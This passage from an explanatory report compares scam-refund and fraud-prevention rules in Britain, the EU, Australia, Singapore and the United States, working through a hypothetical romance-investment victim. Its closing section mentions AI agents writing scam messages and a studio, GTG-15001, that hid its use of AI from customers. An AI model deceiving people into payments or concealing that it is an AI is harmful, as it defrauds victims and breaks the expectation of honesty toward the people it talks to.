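The Council adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but Parliament had not yet voted by 2 November, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Most of the regulation's provisions will apply only 21 months after it enters into force, so even if the EU published it in January 2027, victims couldn't rely on them before the autumn of 2028.

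### Australia, Singapore and the United States

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework is meant to keep the whole cost of scams from falling on banks. The government can designate banks, telephone companies and digital platforms as industries covered by the framework, and only then do similar duties apply to them. A victim can seek compensation from any company that broke its duties. If a platform ignored reports about a fake profile and a bank ignored a suspicious payment, they could share the loss. But the victim has no automatic right to a refund and may have to argue over what each company should have done.

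Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework makes banks, and then telephone companies, pay if they fail in specified duties, but it covers only phishing that leads to payments the customer did not authorise. It does not cover people who willingly pay into a fake investment. The government can also order platforms to act against scams. In September 2025 it ordered Meta to tackle Facebook scams that impersonated government officials, or face a fine of up to S$1 million. That is far smaller than the sums in Meta's documents, although the government can add daily fines if a company continues to disobey.

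In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what customers lose when a thief makes an electronic payment from their account. It generally doesn't help customers who made the payment themselves, and it excludes most wire transfers. The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, introduced in 2024, would have also covered payments that a scammer tricked the customer into making, with the cost split between the customer's bank and the recipient's. The bill expired at the end of that Congress. Victims can still sue, as Alice Lin did, but they can't count on a settlement.

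### Five transfers to a fake investment

Suppose a woman meets a man on a social app. Over ten weeks she sends five bank transfers of 12,000 each, in her own currency, to a fake investment he recommended. When she tries to withdraw her 60,000, the man disappears.

In Britain, her bank would owe her £59,900 if she sent the money to other people's British accounts, claimed within 13 months of the last payment and was not grossly careless. If the five payments went to five different banks, each would repay her bank £5,990. If she had lost £110,000, the cap would have left at least £25,000 unreimbursed. If she had first moved the money to her own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, the scheme would normally have paid her nothing, because it doesn't cover transfers between a customer's own accounts. The app would owe her nothing in any of these cases.

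In the EU, once the new regulation applies, whether she got her money back would depend on what the banks knew. She would have no automatic refund, because the man didn't pose as her bank. If another bank had warned hers about the receiving account after the third transfer, and her bank then didn't suspend the last two, it would owe her €24,000. If her bank couldn't show that anyone had monitored any of the five payments, it would owe her the full €60,000. Under the regulation's compensation rule, the app would not have to contribute to either sum.

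It is less clear what she would get if her bank had suspended a payment, questioned her and then released it because she insisted. Scammers often coach victims to mislead their banks, so disputes like this would probably be common.

In the United States, neither the victim's bank nor the app would normally owe her anything. She could sue both, but the bank would point out that she had authorised every transfer, and the app would invoke Section 230.

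### Careless customers and delayed payments

A guaranteed refund could make people less careful, as insurance can. British banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. This is weak evidence that people are no more careless than before, though the regulator cites it, because it measures how often banks can prove serious carelessness. The fall in losses is more reassuring, although better checks by banks could have hidden a small increase in carelessness. Refunds also cover only the money, and many victims of long scams lose far more, including a relationship they believed was real.

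Holding suspicious payments also delays legitimate ones. Suppose banks hold 20 payments, of which two are scams worth £4,000 each, and the hold persuades one victim to stop. That saves the victim £4,000 and delays 18 honest customers, or about £222 saved for each customer delayed. Most people would accept a day's wait on those terms, but someone who loses a house because the deposit arrived late would not.

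Since the end of October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for up to four business days if they reasonably suspect fraud. They gained this power within weeks of the refund duty, so the 21% fall in losses may reflect both changes.

The EU regulation would impose a four-hour delay when a customer raises their spending limit online, unless they have opted out. This should help against a caller who needs the money within the hour, but a romance-baiting scammer can tell the victim to raise the limit the day before. Instant transfers are harder to interrupt because the money must arrive within ten seconds, which leaves the bank no time to question anyone.

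Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict a person's account for 30 days at a time if officers believe that person is about to pay a scammer. This much longer interruption could help someone like Jean, who might still have paid after a four-hour wait. But it also lets the police override an adult's decision about their own money, so it is justifiable only if they have good evidence of a scam and the person can appeal.

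### Identity checks and displaced fraud

Requiring every user of a social network to prove their identity would make fake profiles more expensive. It would also create large stores of identity documents that hackers could steal, and could exclude people who need to hide from an abusive partner or a hostile government. Scammers would still be able to buy identities, as the compounds already do, or pay real people to show their faces. Checking advertisers is more worthwhile, because they are businesses seeking customers and there are far fewer of them than users.

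Banks' efforts to share warnings raise similar concerns. The EU regulation would let them exchange details of suspected fraudsters and keep that information for up to five years. An innocent person on such a list could struggle to open an account anywhere. The regulation therefore forbids a bank from closing someone's account solely because of another bank's warning, without making its own assessment.

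Stricter rules in one place can also push fraud elsewhere. The estimated 21% fall in Britain covers only losses over Faster Payments, and some scammers may have moved to cards, foreign transfers or cryptocurrency. This is a serious weakness because romance-baiting scams already rely heavily on cryptocurrency. The EU's checks on financial advertisers apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, so they would not cover a small dating app.

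Displacement is unlikely to cancel the whole benefit. Victims who have to open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange need more help and have more time to reconsider, so some will drop out. The exchange can also question the customer, if the law gives it a reason to. Extending refund duties to exchanges would close the largest gap in the British scheme, though exchanges would probably then refuse some honest customers.

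### Whether it should matter that an AI was involved

These refund rules apply equally whether a person or an AI agent wrote the messages. Victims could rarely prove that an AI was involved, and those deceived by a trafficked worker need the money as much as those deceived by an AI.

Some laws require disclosure. Since 2019, California has banned undisclosed bots that deceive people in order to sell them something. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Scam centres will ignore these rules. The rules are more useful against a business like the studio behind GTG-15001, which distributed apps and took card payments openly enough for regulators to pursue it. Prosecutors could also charge such a studio with fraud, but they would have to prove that it deceived its customers for money.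 Under a disclosure rule, they would only have to show that it hid its use of AI.
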